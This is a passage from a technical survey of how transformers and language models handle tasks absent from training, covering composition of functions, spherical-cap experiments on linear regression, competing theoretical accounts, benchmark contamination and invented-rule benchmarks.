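Without the intermediate results, a network trained on 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences failed on the rest. Ramesh and colleagues point out that it then has to apply all the functions in a single pass through its layers. If it computes function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F then G, but not G then F, unless it also learns copies of the functions in other layers. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can do this, but training did not produce such weights.

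Other researchers had reported that networks sometimes combine functions without writing out the steps. Pruthi and colleagues attribute many of these successes to the fact that different sequences of steps can amount to the same function. For example, the most frequent letter of a word is the same whether or not the letters are sorted first. A network that has learned "sort, then find the most frequent letter" can therefore get "find the most frequent letter, then sort" right without combining anything. If a task is defined as a rule linking inputs to outputs, the two sequences are the same task, so the second isn't unseen.

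They tested this by controlling how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. Networks that gave only the final result reached 70% accuracy when all the test sequences had one and 4% when none did. On sequences of symbol replacements with no equivalents, their accuracy was zero, even for sequences of two. Networks that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on these as long as training and test sequences had the same length.

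This explanation does not cover every success without written steps. Ramesh and colleagues also combined 25 symbol replacements with 25 ways of reordering the string. A network trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could produce the final result for the others, although no two combinations give the same output on every input. They suggest that this works because one operation changes the symbols and the other changes their positions.

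In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found direct evidence that small transformers reuse a learned step. They trained networks on modular addition, which He and colleagues had used to study how networks combine skills. The prompt gave the numbers either directly or as the values of variables it defined. The same part of the network did the addition in both cases, and the networks could handle combinations of variables and numbers that were absent from training. The networks learned to add before they learned to handle variables, so they seem to have attached a new step to an existing one.

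### Long tasks, and who supplies the plan

Tong and colleagues use familiar steps to get around the zero prior of a task absent from training. The model handles each of the task's K steps as a separate in-context problem, using the matching steps of the examples. They prove that the error in the probability of the final answer is at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

error ≤ Σₖ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

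With N examples in the prompt, each step contributes the bound Tong and colleagues gave for a familiar task, plus εₖ, the gap between the actual model and the ideal predictor. Extra examples shrink the first term but may not shrink the second. A single step that is hard to identify, or that the model carries out badly, can ruin the whole result.

They tested this with small transformers trained on three operations mod 17: add 1, double, and subtract 3. Applied in that order, these turn x into 2x − 1, a task left out of training. They also tried a plan that reaches the same answer through two operations that were not in training, x + 2 and 2x − 2, followed by subtracting 3. The table gives the average probability of a wrong answer.

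| Examples in the prompt | No plan | Plan with familiar steps | Plan with unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.456 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.072 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.904 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.898 |

Writing out intermediate results is evidently not enough, because the plan with unfamiliar steps is just as long and correct. The bound was also close to the actual error. With 64 examples, the errors of the three familiar steps added up to 0.00785, and the final error was 0.00783.

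A test with the language model Llama-3.2-3B gave a similar result on seven-digit addition. The model did better than when answering directly if it used a plan made of six-digit addition and other operations that the researchers had trained separately. It did worse with a plan that required seven-digit additions along the way than with no plan.

The theorem and both experiments take the plan as given. Tong and colleagues say they study how a model carries out a decomposition, not how it discovers one. The parity experiments have the same limit, since every example shows the running parity, and so do those of Ramesh and colleagues, where the prompt lists the functions in order. Someone who has only inputs and final answers must also find the steps, and choosing one of D subtasks at each of K steps gives D^K possible plans.

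In the arithmetic mod 17, choosing one of three operations at each of three steps gives only 27 possible plans, few enough to check against the examples one by one. The network without a plan still failed with 64 examples. It had been trained only on single operations, so its training never required such a search.

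## Where the views disagree: new tasks outside the trained region of one family

The accounts largely agree about new tasks from a region that training sampled densely, but they disagree about new tasks from a region of the family that training left out entirely. The clearest test is the spherical-cap experiment of Goddard and colleagues, which places new tasks at a known angle from the training tasks and keeps everything else the same.

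### The spherical-cap experiment

Every task vector in this experiment has length 1, so the possible tasks are the points on a sphere in 10 dimensions. Goddard and colleagues chose one direction and drew training tasks uniformly from the cap of vectors within an angle φ of it. At φ = 90° the cap is half the sphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. They trained a 10-layer transformer for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each network saw about 7.4 million prompts, each with a newly drawn task and up to 50 examples. They then measured the error on tasks in bands 5° wide, at increasing angles from the cap's centre.

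Without noise, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle, even for tasks almost opposite the centre, some 55° from the nearest training task. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. A second set of runs with different starting weights gave consistent results. Both thresholds are approximate because the cap size was varied in steps of 15°.

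In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers 94% of it and a 135° cap covers over 99%. The networks above the threshold therefore missed only a small part of the task space, though they saw no tasks from that part during training.

#### What the networks learned on each side of the threshold

Goddard and colleagues compared the networks with ordinary least squares on new tasks from inside the cap. With few examples, networks trained on small caps were more accurate than least squares because they had learned roughly where the task vector must lie. The advantage can be large. For a 15° cap, predicting with the average training task gives a squared error of about 0.05 before any examples, whereas least squares still averages 0.1 after nine examples. But with many examples, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Networks trained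 on caps above the threshold performed much like least squares at every prompt length, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after 10 examples.

Small-cap networks developed this specialisation in two stages. Early in training on a 45° cap, the loss followed that of a network given only the component of its inputs along the cap's centre. The network learned to use the other directions later. This order fits the feature-learning account, in which training picks up the strongest shared direction first. In a 45° cap, the average squared component of a task vector along the centre is about 13 times as large as in any other direction.

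Another test changed the length of the task vectors. Networks trained on caps of about 45° or more also solved tasks with vectors shorter than 1 that pointed into the same cap. A predictor limited to task vectors of length 1 would have an error of at least 0.25 on a vector of length 0.5. So networks trained on caps between 45° and 120° no longer relied on the length of the training vectors but still relied on their direction.

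#### Varying the number of tasks as well

In these runs the supply of tasks was unlimited. To separate the effect of the tasks' spread from the effect of their number, Goddard and colleagues then trained networks on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks at each of the 12 angles. They ran each combination four times, for 480 networks in total. They divided each loss by the largest loss possible for the region tested and counted a result below 0.01 as success.

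| Region of the diagram | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Fails | Fails |
| Many tasks, small cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many tasks, large cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundary for tasks on the far side ran diagonally across the diagram, so success depends on both the number of tasks and the angle. With few tasks, a wide cap hurt performance even inside the cap, probably because the same number of tasks was spread more thinly.

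Success with 2,048 tasks or fewer seems to conflict with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks needed over 16,000 in 8 dimensions. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. With 2,048 tasks, each task in the cap experiment appeared about 3,600 times, close to the 3,900 times for each of 32,768 tasks in the earlier experiment. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found direct evidence that repetition matters. They trained networks on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks moved from recognising tasks towards a general rule. When the amount of data per rare task was held fixed, this change disappeared over the range they could test. Longer training on the same lists might therefore shift the boundaries in the diagram.

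#### Classification and nonlinear functions

Other functions also have a threshold, but at different angles. When the output was only the sign of w·x, the threshold was about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also tried small neural networks with three inputs and 12 parameters, y = w₂·ReLU(W₁x). The threshold was again about 135° when they drew W₁ and w₂ from caps on two separate spheres, but about 60° when they drew all 12 parameters from one cap.

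The 60° result is hard to compare with the others because a large angle between two tasks' parameters doesn't always mean that their functions differ. At the centre of that cap and at the opposite pole, w₂ is zero, so the function is zero everywhere. These two tasks are identical even though their parameters are 180° apart. Goddard and colleagues also note that tasks near the two poles resemble one another more than they resemble tasks near the equator.

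### What each account predicts for the caps

Goddard and colleagues left an analytic theory of the threshold to later work, and Kwon and colleagues write that the way the experiment defines tasks made theoretical analysis "intractable". The predictions below are therefore inferences from each account's assumptions, not published results.

#### Recognition

The recognition account, in its strict form, predicts failure outside every cap smaller than the full sphere. The best predictor for someone who assumes that all tasks come from the cap is the posterior mean

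ŵ = ∫ w p(w) Πⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, w) dw / ∫ p(w) Πⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, w) dw

where p(w) is zero outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues conclude that ŵ must stay inside the cap. Strictly, an average of vectors on the cap can lie slightly beneath its surface, but with nearly 50 examples the posterior is narrow and the difference is small. At best, the predictor picks the vector in the cap nearest to the new task.

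For a task 175° from the centre and a 120° cap, the nearest vector in the cap is 55° away, which gives a squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or 0.85. For a 90° cap the error is 1.83, worse than the 1.0 from always answering zero. The transformers trained on wide caps had errors close to zero. Even below the threshold, those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success outside the cap. A Bayesian account can fit this only if it gives the network a wider prior than its training tasks support, and Goddard and colleagues leave open what that prior would be.

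Guarantees based on how common a task was in training do not help here. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) bounds the error on a new task distribution by the error on the training distribution multiplied by the largest ratio of the new density to the training density. Heavier-tailed training distributions keep this ratio smaller for unusual tasks, though they somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Outside a cap the training density is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. If 1% of the training tasks came from the whole sphere, the ratio for tests on the whole sphere would be at most 100.

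#### Shared features and the span

Kwon and colleagues suggest that transformers succeed outside the training distribution because the new tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. This cannot explain the threshold, because even a 15° cap spans the entire space. Their explanation is consistent with an experiment that Goddard and colleagues discuss, in which Hill and colleagues (2025) found that transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to all those in training.

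For prompts of finite length, the theory behind the span condition also implies that linear attention favours directions in which the training tasks vary most. But it predicts the wrong pattern of errors. The prediction of one-layer linear attention is proportional to the outputs in the prompt. Replacing w with −w reverses the sign of every output, so the prediction also reverses and the error stays the same. The layer must therefore do exactly as well at the pole opposite the cap as at the cap's centre.

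For a 15° cap and 50 noiseless examples, the best weights give a squared error of about 0.05 at both poles and 0.62 at the equator. For a 90° cap, the weights are identical to those for the whole sphere, because a hemisphere and its mirror image together make up the sphere. The alignment measure of Letey and colleagues, which compares covariances, likewise gives a band of tasks and its mirror image the same score. However, transformers trained on small caps failed on tasks on the far side of the sphere. Kwon and colleagues confirmed their theory on a six-layer GPT-2, but those tests used task distributions symmetric about zero, so they could not reveal a difference between w and −w.

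#### A starting guess

What linear attention lacks is a way to prefer the cap's centre to its opposite. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, showed that adding a linear version of the fully connected layer supplies one. The best such block estimates the task vector as

ŵ = β + Γ · (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)xᵢ

Here β is a starting guess stored in the weights, and the examples correct it in one step. For Gaussian tasks, the best β is provably the mean of the training tasks, and linear attention alone cannot match the block when this mean is not zero. In six-layer GPT-2 models trained on noiseless tasks in 20 dimensions with a mean of zero, the loss was 0.003 with the fully connected layers and 0.024 without them. When every coordinate of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with these layers and 8.871 without them.

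The error of this formula depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, so we can also calculate it for caps. In 10 dimensions with 50 examples and a 90° cap, the error is 0.15 at the cap's centre and 0.44 at the opposite pole. With a 120° cap, the errors are 0.18 and 0.21. A starting guess would therefore explain why networks trained on small caps fail on the far side, and why this failure almost disappears by 120°.

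However, the explanation does not fit the results across dimensions. Goddard and colleagues found the threshold near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, but the mean of a cap depends strongly on dimension.

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere, 3 dimensions | Share of the sphere, 10 dimensions | Length of the mean task, 3 dimensions | Length of the mean task, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
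| 45° | 15% | 0.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 120° | 75% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 135° | 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.006 |

A 120° cap in three dimensions has about the same mean as a 90° cap in ten dimensions. For the 120° cap, the formula gives an error at the far pole nearly three times the error at the centre. If the mean set the threshold, the threshold in three dimensions would have to be near 158° to match the mean of 0.04 in ten dimensions. A difference that large would be visible even in steps of 15°. The same argument applies to the share of the sphere that training covers.

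#### Loss and complexity

The account based on a trade-off between loss and complexity allows for a threshold. A predictor specialised to a cap must store the cap's centre and angle, which least squares does not. It predicts better when examples are scarce, but this advantage shrinks as the cap widens, and beyond some angle it no longer outweighs the extra complexity. Noise makes knowledge of the cap useful even after 10 examples, so a noisy task should need a wider cap before the model learns the general rule, as Goddard and colleagues found.

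Nobody has used the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues to calculate the angle, and two observations suggest that this would be difficult. First, the specialised predictor's advantage over least squares depends strongly on the dimension. At the first prediction in each prompt, least squares has no examples yet and predicts zero. Using the mean task instead lowers the squared error by the square of the mean's length, which for a 120° cap is 0.06 in three dimensions and 0.001 in ten. Later predictions also contribute to the loss, so this is not a full calculation, but one would expect such a large change in the advantage to move the threshold. Second, Goddard and colleagues found the threshold in the same place with two, three and ten layers, although one might expect depth to move it too, since a more powerful network should learn the specialised rule more easily.

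The recombination account makes no clear prediction because the prompts do not divide a linear function into steps. So none of the accounts explains why the threshold is near 120° and stays there when the dimension changes.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

A simple check would be to repeat the experiment on the same caps with one-layer linear attention. The theory predicts equal errors at the two poles and, for small caps, the largest errors at the equator. If this held while a layer with a starting guess failed on the far side, it would trace that failure to the starting guess. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test, but they trained and tested on the same distribution of tasks. Their mean task vector was also about 10 times as long as the typical distance of a task from it, whereas on a 120° cap in 10 dimensions the mean is about 1/25 as long as that distance.

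Another test would reverse the sign of half the training vectors, so that the training region becomes two opposite caps. This removes the mean but leaves the covariance matrix about zero unchanged. Caps of 60° leave out the band from 60° to 120°. Linear attention should learn the same weights from two caps as from one, while the strict recognition account predicts failure in the band. If a transformer trained on two caps solved tasks in the band with a much smaller cap angle than a single cap requires, the mean would be an important part of the obstacle.

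Longer training would test the complexity account. A specialised predictor fits the training tasks better on every cap smaller than the full sphere, so under the formula, networks should eventually learn it. The threshold would then move gradually towards 180° as training continued, most visibly with noise or in few dimensions, where its advantage is larger. Goddard and colleagues describe their networks as converged after 58,000 steps, but they did not report runs many times longer.

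It may also be possible to look inside the networks. In experiments with three common tasks, Yan and colleagues found that the middle-layer activations for these tasks lay largely in a small subspace. A prompt's position within it followed the Bayesian probabilities of the three tasks. Activations for unseen tasks moved out of this subspace as the number of rare training tasks grew. The researchers then suppressed either this subspace or a second one chosen for its effect on the rare tasks. The table gives the share of the examples' benefit that each intervention destroyed for linear regression in six dimensions.

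| Part of the activations suppressed | Common tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace of the common tasks | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Second subspace | 3.0% | 85.4% |

A random subspace of the same size made little difference. One network can therefore contain both a mechanism that recognises its common tasks and another that solves new ones. However, the unseen tasks were new draws from the wider distribution, which is the mildest kind of unseen task. In a network trained on a wide cap, the same intervention could show whether tasks on the far side use the same mechanism as tasks inside the cap. If the network has simply learned least squares, damaging that mechanism should affect both groups of tasks equally.

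### Changing the inputs instead of the tasks

A model can also fail on a familiar task because its inputs are unfamiliar. Goddard and colleagues reversed their experiment, drawing task vectors from the whole sphere and inputs from a cap. They again found a threshold, at about 105°, though it was less sharp. They suggest that transformers failed on shifted inputs in an earlier study by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz because the training inputs were too similar to one another.

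Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, derived the error exactly for one layer of softmax attention. Their training inputs are K fixed vectors v₁, …, v_K, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The tasks are linear functions with Gaussian task vectors, and there is no noise. The layer answers a query by finding examples with the same input and copying their outputs, so its success depends on whether attention picks out the right examples. After training, Deng and colleagues replace the inputs with a new set of K perpendicular vectors. The attention score between an example u′ and a query u is then

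score = c · [u′·Pu − (u′·v̄)(u·v̄)]

where P is the projection onto the span of the training inputs, v̄ is the unit vector in the direction of their average, and c is a positive constant. The layer thus compares inputs after discarding two things, everything outside the training span and the component along v̄. All the training inputs have the same component along v̄, so it could never help to tell them apart.

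The formula implies two cases in which the layer spreads attention evenly over all the inputs, which Deng and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. If the new inputs are all at right angles to the training inputs, every score is zero and the layer fails on every query. If the new inputs span the same space as the training inputs, the layer still fails on a query that points exactly along v̄.

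Suppose the training inputs are (1,0) and (0,1). For the query (1,0), the matching example scores c/2 and the other scores −c/2, so for large c the layer copies the correct output. If both inputs are rotated by 90°, to (0,1) and (−1,0), both examples score c/2 for either query, so the layer returns the average of the two outputs. This happens even though one of these inputs is unchanged from training and the other has only changed sign. If the rotation is 45° instead, one query points along v̄ and the layer can only guess its output, but it can still answer the other query.

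Linear attention can handle any new task in the span of the training tasks, but in this softmax model, success on a new input also depends on its position within the span. The model is an extreme case because it trains on only K distinct inputs. Goddard and colleagues drew new training inputs from all over a cap for every prompt, which may be why their networks could handle inputs outside the cap once it was wide enough.

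Simulations with four inputs in eight dimensions matched the formula. Deng and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, only on examples from fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its error rose with distance from the fiction examples in three of four other genres, but fluctuated in the fourth. BERT served as an ordinary classifier, so the BERT results only indirectly support a theory of in-context learning.

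### A general solution that training did not find

In the cap experiment, training on part of the task space produced a rule that worked on all of it. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, found the opposite in a simple recall task. Each sentence ends with a trigger word that also appeared earlier, and the network has to predict the word that followed it there. The vocabulary had 60 words, including five triggers and four words that could be the answer during training. The test used answers other than these four.

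A one-layer transformer can represent a solution for any answer. Its attention finds the position just after the earlier trigger and copies the word there, whatever it is. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang proved that if the weights are restricted to this form and training only adjusts their strength, the loss approaches zero. The network also predicts an unseen output word with a probability of at least

e^(ηt) / (e^(ηt) + N − 1)

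where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and N is the size of the vocabulary. For 60 words, this passes one half once ηt exceeds about 4.1.

They then trained all the weights in the ordinary way. Several of these networks also reached zero training loss, but none could predict the unseen words, and their loss on those words grew during training. Fixing the other weights in the right form and training only the attention matrix was not enough. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also proved, for a case with a single trigger and two output words, that gradient descent leaves this matrix pointing about 55° away from the general solution.

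Much of the failure may come from a shortcut that the training sentences allowed. In the experiments, all words except the triggers and the answer were drawn from words that were never answers. Each noiseless sentence therefore contained only one of the four output words, and a network could reach zero loss by copying that word without using the trigger. This shortcut fails when the answer is a new word. Cole and colleagues identified a similar problem for linear systems, where weights that solve every training task can still be wrong for others.

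The experiment therefore shows that a network can be able to represent a general solution and reach a perfect training loss without learning that solution. It doesn't show that training would still miss the solution if the data ruled out the shortcut. Scattering the other output words through each sentence would test this, because the network would then need the trigger to tell which output word was the answer.

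## Where the views disagree: new families of tasks and large language models

Least squares solves every linear task but can't solve nonlinear ones. A network that has learned this rule may therefore solve every task in one family and fail on all others. The accounts disagree about whether training on some families can prepare a network for a different one. The question matters most for language models, because people give them many kinds of tasks that nobody listed in advance.

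### Choosing among trained families

A network trained on several families first has to identify which one a prompt comes from. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested this with the same 9.5-million-parameter design that Garg and colleagues used. Half the training prompts came from linear functions of 20 inputs, and half from sparse linear functions that used only two of the 20. With 16 examples, the network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. On functions that used about four inputs, its predictions lay between those of the two specialised networks.

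This suggested that a network might combine the families of functions it was trained on to fit a new one. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by training a network on straight lines and cosine waves, then giving it weighted sums of a line and a wave. It did reasonably well when one part dominated the sum. When neither dominated, its predictions were erratic, even though it could fit lines and waves separately.

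They also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network still worked on fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate.

### Fitting a new family with an old one

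When the new family is far from the trained ones, a network's errors can show what it is doing. Wang and colleagues' transformer trained on linear functions behaved like a fitted linear model on other families. They also trained one transformer on quadratic functions and another on small ReLU networks, and found the same pattern. With enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its own training family fitted to the prompt by gradient descent.

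The network trained on linear functions of 20 inputs also had a peak in its error on new families at exactly 20 examples. Linear regression typically shows this double-descent peak when there are as many equations as unknowns, so the network was apparently still doing linear regression even though that method did not suit the data.

How well this works depends on how closely the old family can approximate the new one. For a standard Gaussian input x, the best linear approximation to x³ is 3x, which accounts for 9/15, or 60%, of the variance. The best linear approximation to x² again accounts for none. A network limited to linear functions would therefore seem to have partly learned cubic functions and failed on quadratic ones, although it had learned neither.

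Wang and colleagues also trained one network on all three families and tested it on four others: square roots, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and small networks with sigmoid units. It did about as well on each as the best of the three single-family networks, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. This is unsurprising because ReLU networks can approximate a very wide range of functions.

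They derived a similar preference mathematically, for an ideal predictor whose training families are clusters of linear tasks, each with its own typical inputs. The weight it gives to family α relative to family β is

weight(α) / weight(β) = (π_α/π_β) · exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_fit)

where π_α and π_β are the families' shares of the training data. With long prompts, Ψ_inputs is positive if the inputs look more like those of α. Under some further assumptions, Ψ_fit is at least zero if α fits the examples with a smaller average squared error. This is the recognition account applied to families. The predictor favours the trained family that fits best, even if none of them is right.

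### Three levels of generalisation

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of generalisation. In intra-task generalisation, a network solves new members of a family it was trained on. In inter-problem generalisation, it solves combinations of functions that it was trained on only separately. Intra-problem generalisation lies between the two. Here the network has trained on at least one kind of combination, such as sin(x) + sin(2x), and has to solve others, such as sin(x) + cos(2x).

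One experiment compared intra-problem with inter-problem generalisation by training two GPT-2 networks on equal amounts of data. Both were trained on multiples of sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x) and cos(2x). One was also trained on multiples of sin(3x), and the other on sums of sin(x) and sin(2x). The table gives their average squared errors after at least 30 examples.

| Test functions | Trained on single functions only | Also trained on one kind of sum | Random guesses |
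|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared functions | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| Six new kinds of sum | 0.051 | 0.0017 | 0.14 |

Training on one kind of sum thus reduced the error on new kinds about thirtyfold. The first network had its lowest errors on sin(x) + cos(x) and sin(2x) + cos(2x). A sine and a cosine of the same frequency add up to a single shifted wave, so these sums are much like the functions it was trained on.

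Both networks had learned all the parts, but only the second had been trained to add them. The span of the trained functions includes all the sums, so this result fits the recombination account better than the one based on shared features. Ramesh and colleagues likewise found that networks need training in combining steps. The result was similar for products, where training on one kind of product cut the error on the product of all four functions from 0.051 to 0.010, and training on four kinds cut it to 0.007.

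Zhang and colleagues then asked whether pretraining on a large amount of text removes the need for this practice. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3 on single functions, and it still failed to learn compositions of them in context. When they included a few kinds of composition in the fine-tuning data, it learned others.

#### Tool use and translation

They found a weaker version of the same pattern in two practical tasks. In the first, they trained two versions of LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023, to call APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request things from each other. They trained one version on requests that needed a single tool, and the other on a set that included requests that needed several.

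In the second, they trained networks from scratch on English and German text, so they knew what the networks had seen. They trained one network to translate German into English and the other to translate mixed German-English sentences into German. The test was to translate mixed sentences into English. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Test | Relevant training | Score without examples | Score with examples | Gain from examples |
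|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to several tools (% correct) | Single-tool requests | 24.1 | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| Calls to several tools (% correct) | Several-tool requests | 29.0 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixed text into English (BLEU) | German into English | 33.3 | 34.7 | 1.4 |
| Mixed text into English (BLEU) | Mixed text into German | 35.7 | 37.7 | 2.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing tasks in training improves in-context learning, but most of the improvement appears even without examples in the prompt. Training on several-tool requests raised accuracy by 4.9 points without examples, and adding examples widened the lead by only 0.8. In translation, the lead was 2.4 points without examples and 3.0 with them. So the experiments mainly show that mixed training builds more useful skills into the weights, and they are only weak evidence that it makes a model better at learning from a prompt. Mixed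 training also did worse than specialised training on ordinary German-to-English translation with examples, scoring 24.4 against 26.7.

### Learning a new dataset after training on thousands

The most encouraging early result came from training on far more varied tasks. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) started with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. To make a new task, the researchers replaced each pixel with a random weighted sum of all the pixels and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer saw labelled images from one task and had to classify the next image.

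With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but it failed on new tasks. It learned new tasks from their examples only when it had at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks and the network was large enough. Kirsch and colleagues then tested it on entirely different images. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of an ordinary network trained on the same examples by gradient descent. Guessing would give about 10%.

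| Images in the new task | Transformer trained on MNIST tasks | Gradient descent on the 99 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of objects | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer did as well on clothing after training on digits as it did after training on clothing. For gradient descent, too, 99 examples were too few, so the low scores in the last two rows do not show a failure of transfer.

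However, the new tasks may be more like the training tasks than the pictures suggest. Mixing the pixels removes each image's spatial layout, so shirts and digits both become lists of numbers, and lists from the same class tend to be similar. A rule that compares the query with the labelled examples works for both. If so, the result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues. Each network applied the rule it had learned, but comparing images works on many datasets, whereas linear regression works only on data that are close to linear.

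### Instruction tuning on held-out tasks

In 2021, several groups tried something similar with language tasks. One method, instruction tuning, further trains a pretrained language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google sorted about 60 datasets into clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. They tuned their model, FLAN, on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out. Without any worked examples, FLAN did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But the same tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks.

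Victor Sanh and colleagues also reported success on held-out kinds of task with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. These two projects mostly tested whether models could follow instructions. MetaICL, by Sewon Min and colleagues, was closer to in-context learning because its training and test prompts both consisted of worked examples.

These results do not necessarily contradict the failures of small transformers on new families, because the researchers held the test clusters out of the tuning data but not out of pretraining. Pretraining on much of the web could already have included many translations and comprehension questions, and tuning may only have taught the model to use existing skills on request. Later researchers therefore paid more attention to contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.

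### Why "unseen" is hard to establish for a language model

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other items from the same distribution as the test. At the third level, a model may have been trained extensively on the same kind of task even if none of the test questions were in its training data. Searching that data for copies of the questions is therefore not enough to show that the task is unseen.

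*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difference with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three such problems may need to reason to solve a fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. Although the problem is new in both cases, only the first model's success is good evidence that it can handle a new kind of task.

The tasks in a large text corpus also overlap and are hard to separate and label (*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, 2026). If a model has seen French paired with English and English paired with German, it is unclear whether French to German counts as a new task. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of the most capable models. *COGITAO* (2025), a work on visual reasoning, notes that this secrecy makes it impossible to test these models against a known training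 distribution.

This uncertainty can also distort comparisons between models. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B did far better than the other models on a public dataset of sentence pairs. It may have learned better, or its training data may have included the dataset.

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by disguising familiar tasks, inventing new rules, and training models from scratch on known data.

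### Remapped labels and ciphers

The simplest way to make a familiar task look new is to replace its labels. A prompt might mark good film reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", a pairing that is unlikely to occur in any training text. Language models can often classify new reviews correctly from such examples, and some researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned a new task.

Wang and colleagues tested this interpretation with a small transformer. In each prompt, a linear function sorted the inputs into classes, and a random shift determined the label for each class. When trained on a wide enough range of shifts, the network could use labels it had never seen. But the network failed when they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, even though the right label was usually in the prompt. It had learned to copy the label of a similar example, but the way it measured similarity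 was fixed in training. A language model that classifies reviews as "foo" and "bar" may likewise rely on a distinction between good and bad reviews that it learned in training.

They then tested Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, on a rule it could not have seen in training, in which a random matrix assigned words to ten classes based on their internal vectors. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same words recurred and it could copy their labels.

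The failure is hard to interpret because the rule is difficult as well as new. Llama-3-8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 41,000 entries, too many for a few hundred examples to determine. Wang and colleagues showed that a GPT-2 could learn the task after training on others like it. But training can also teach a network which directions matter, and that information was not available to Llama.

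#### Changing the words in the input

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, disguised the inputs instead of the labels by replacing some words in each prompt with other words. In one version the code was consistent, so "school" might always become "apple". In the other, each occurrence of "school" became a different random word, so nobody could recover the original. Recognising the task from the remaining words should help equally in both versions, so any extra accuracy with the consistent code has to come from patterns in the prompt.

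With 20 examples, the consistent code gave higher accuracy than the random one in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 scored 72.3% with the consistent code and 64.7% with the random one. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored higher overall, but the gap between the two codes was no larger.

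This is good evidence that the models learned something from the prompt, but weaker evidence that they learned the code, because Fang and colleagues chose examples that shared replaced words with the query. If "today" stood for "love", a model could learn that "today" occurs in positive reviews without learning that it meant "love".

### Invented rules and puzzles

A model is less likely to already know the answer when the material is invented. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long documents, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some documents described the laws of fictional countries or the syntax of invented programming languages. Others altered real facts or used very specialised knowledge. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. It solved less than 1% without the documents, so its successes depended almost entirely on information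 in the prompt.

The scoring was strict because a model had to meet every criterion for a task, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each one would score about 25%. The ten models also date from 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger ones.

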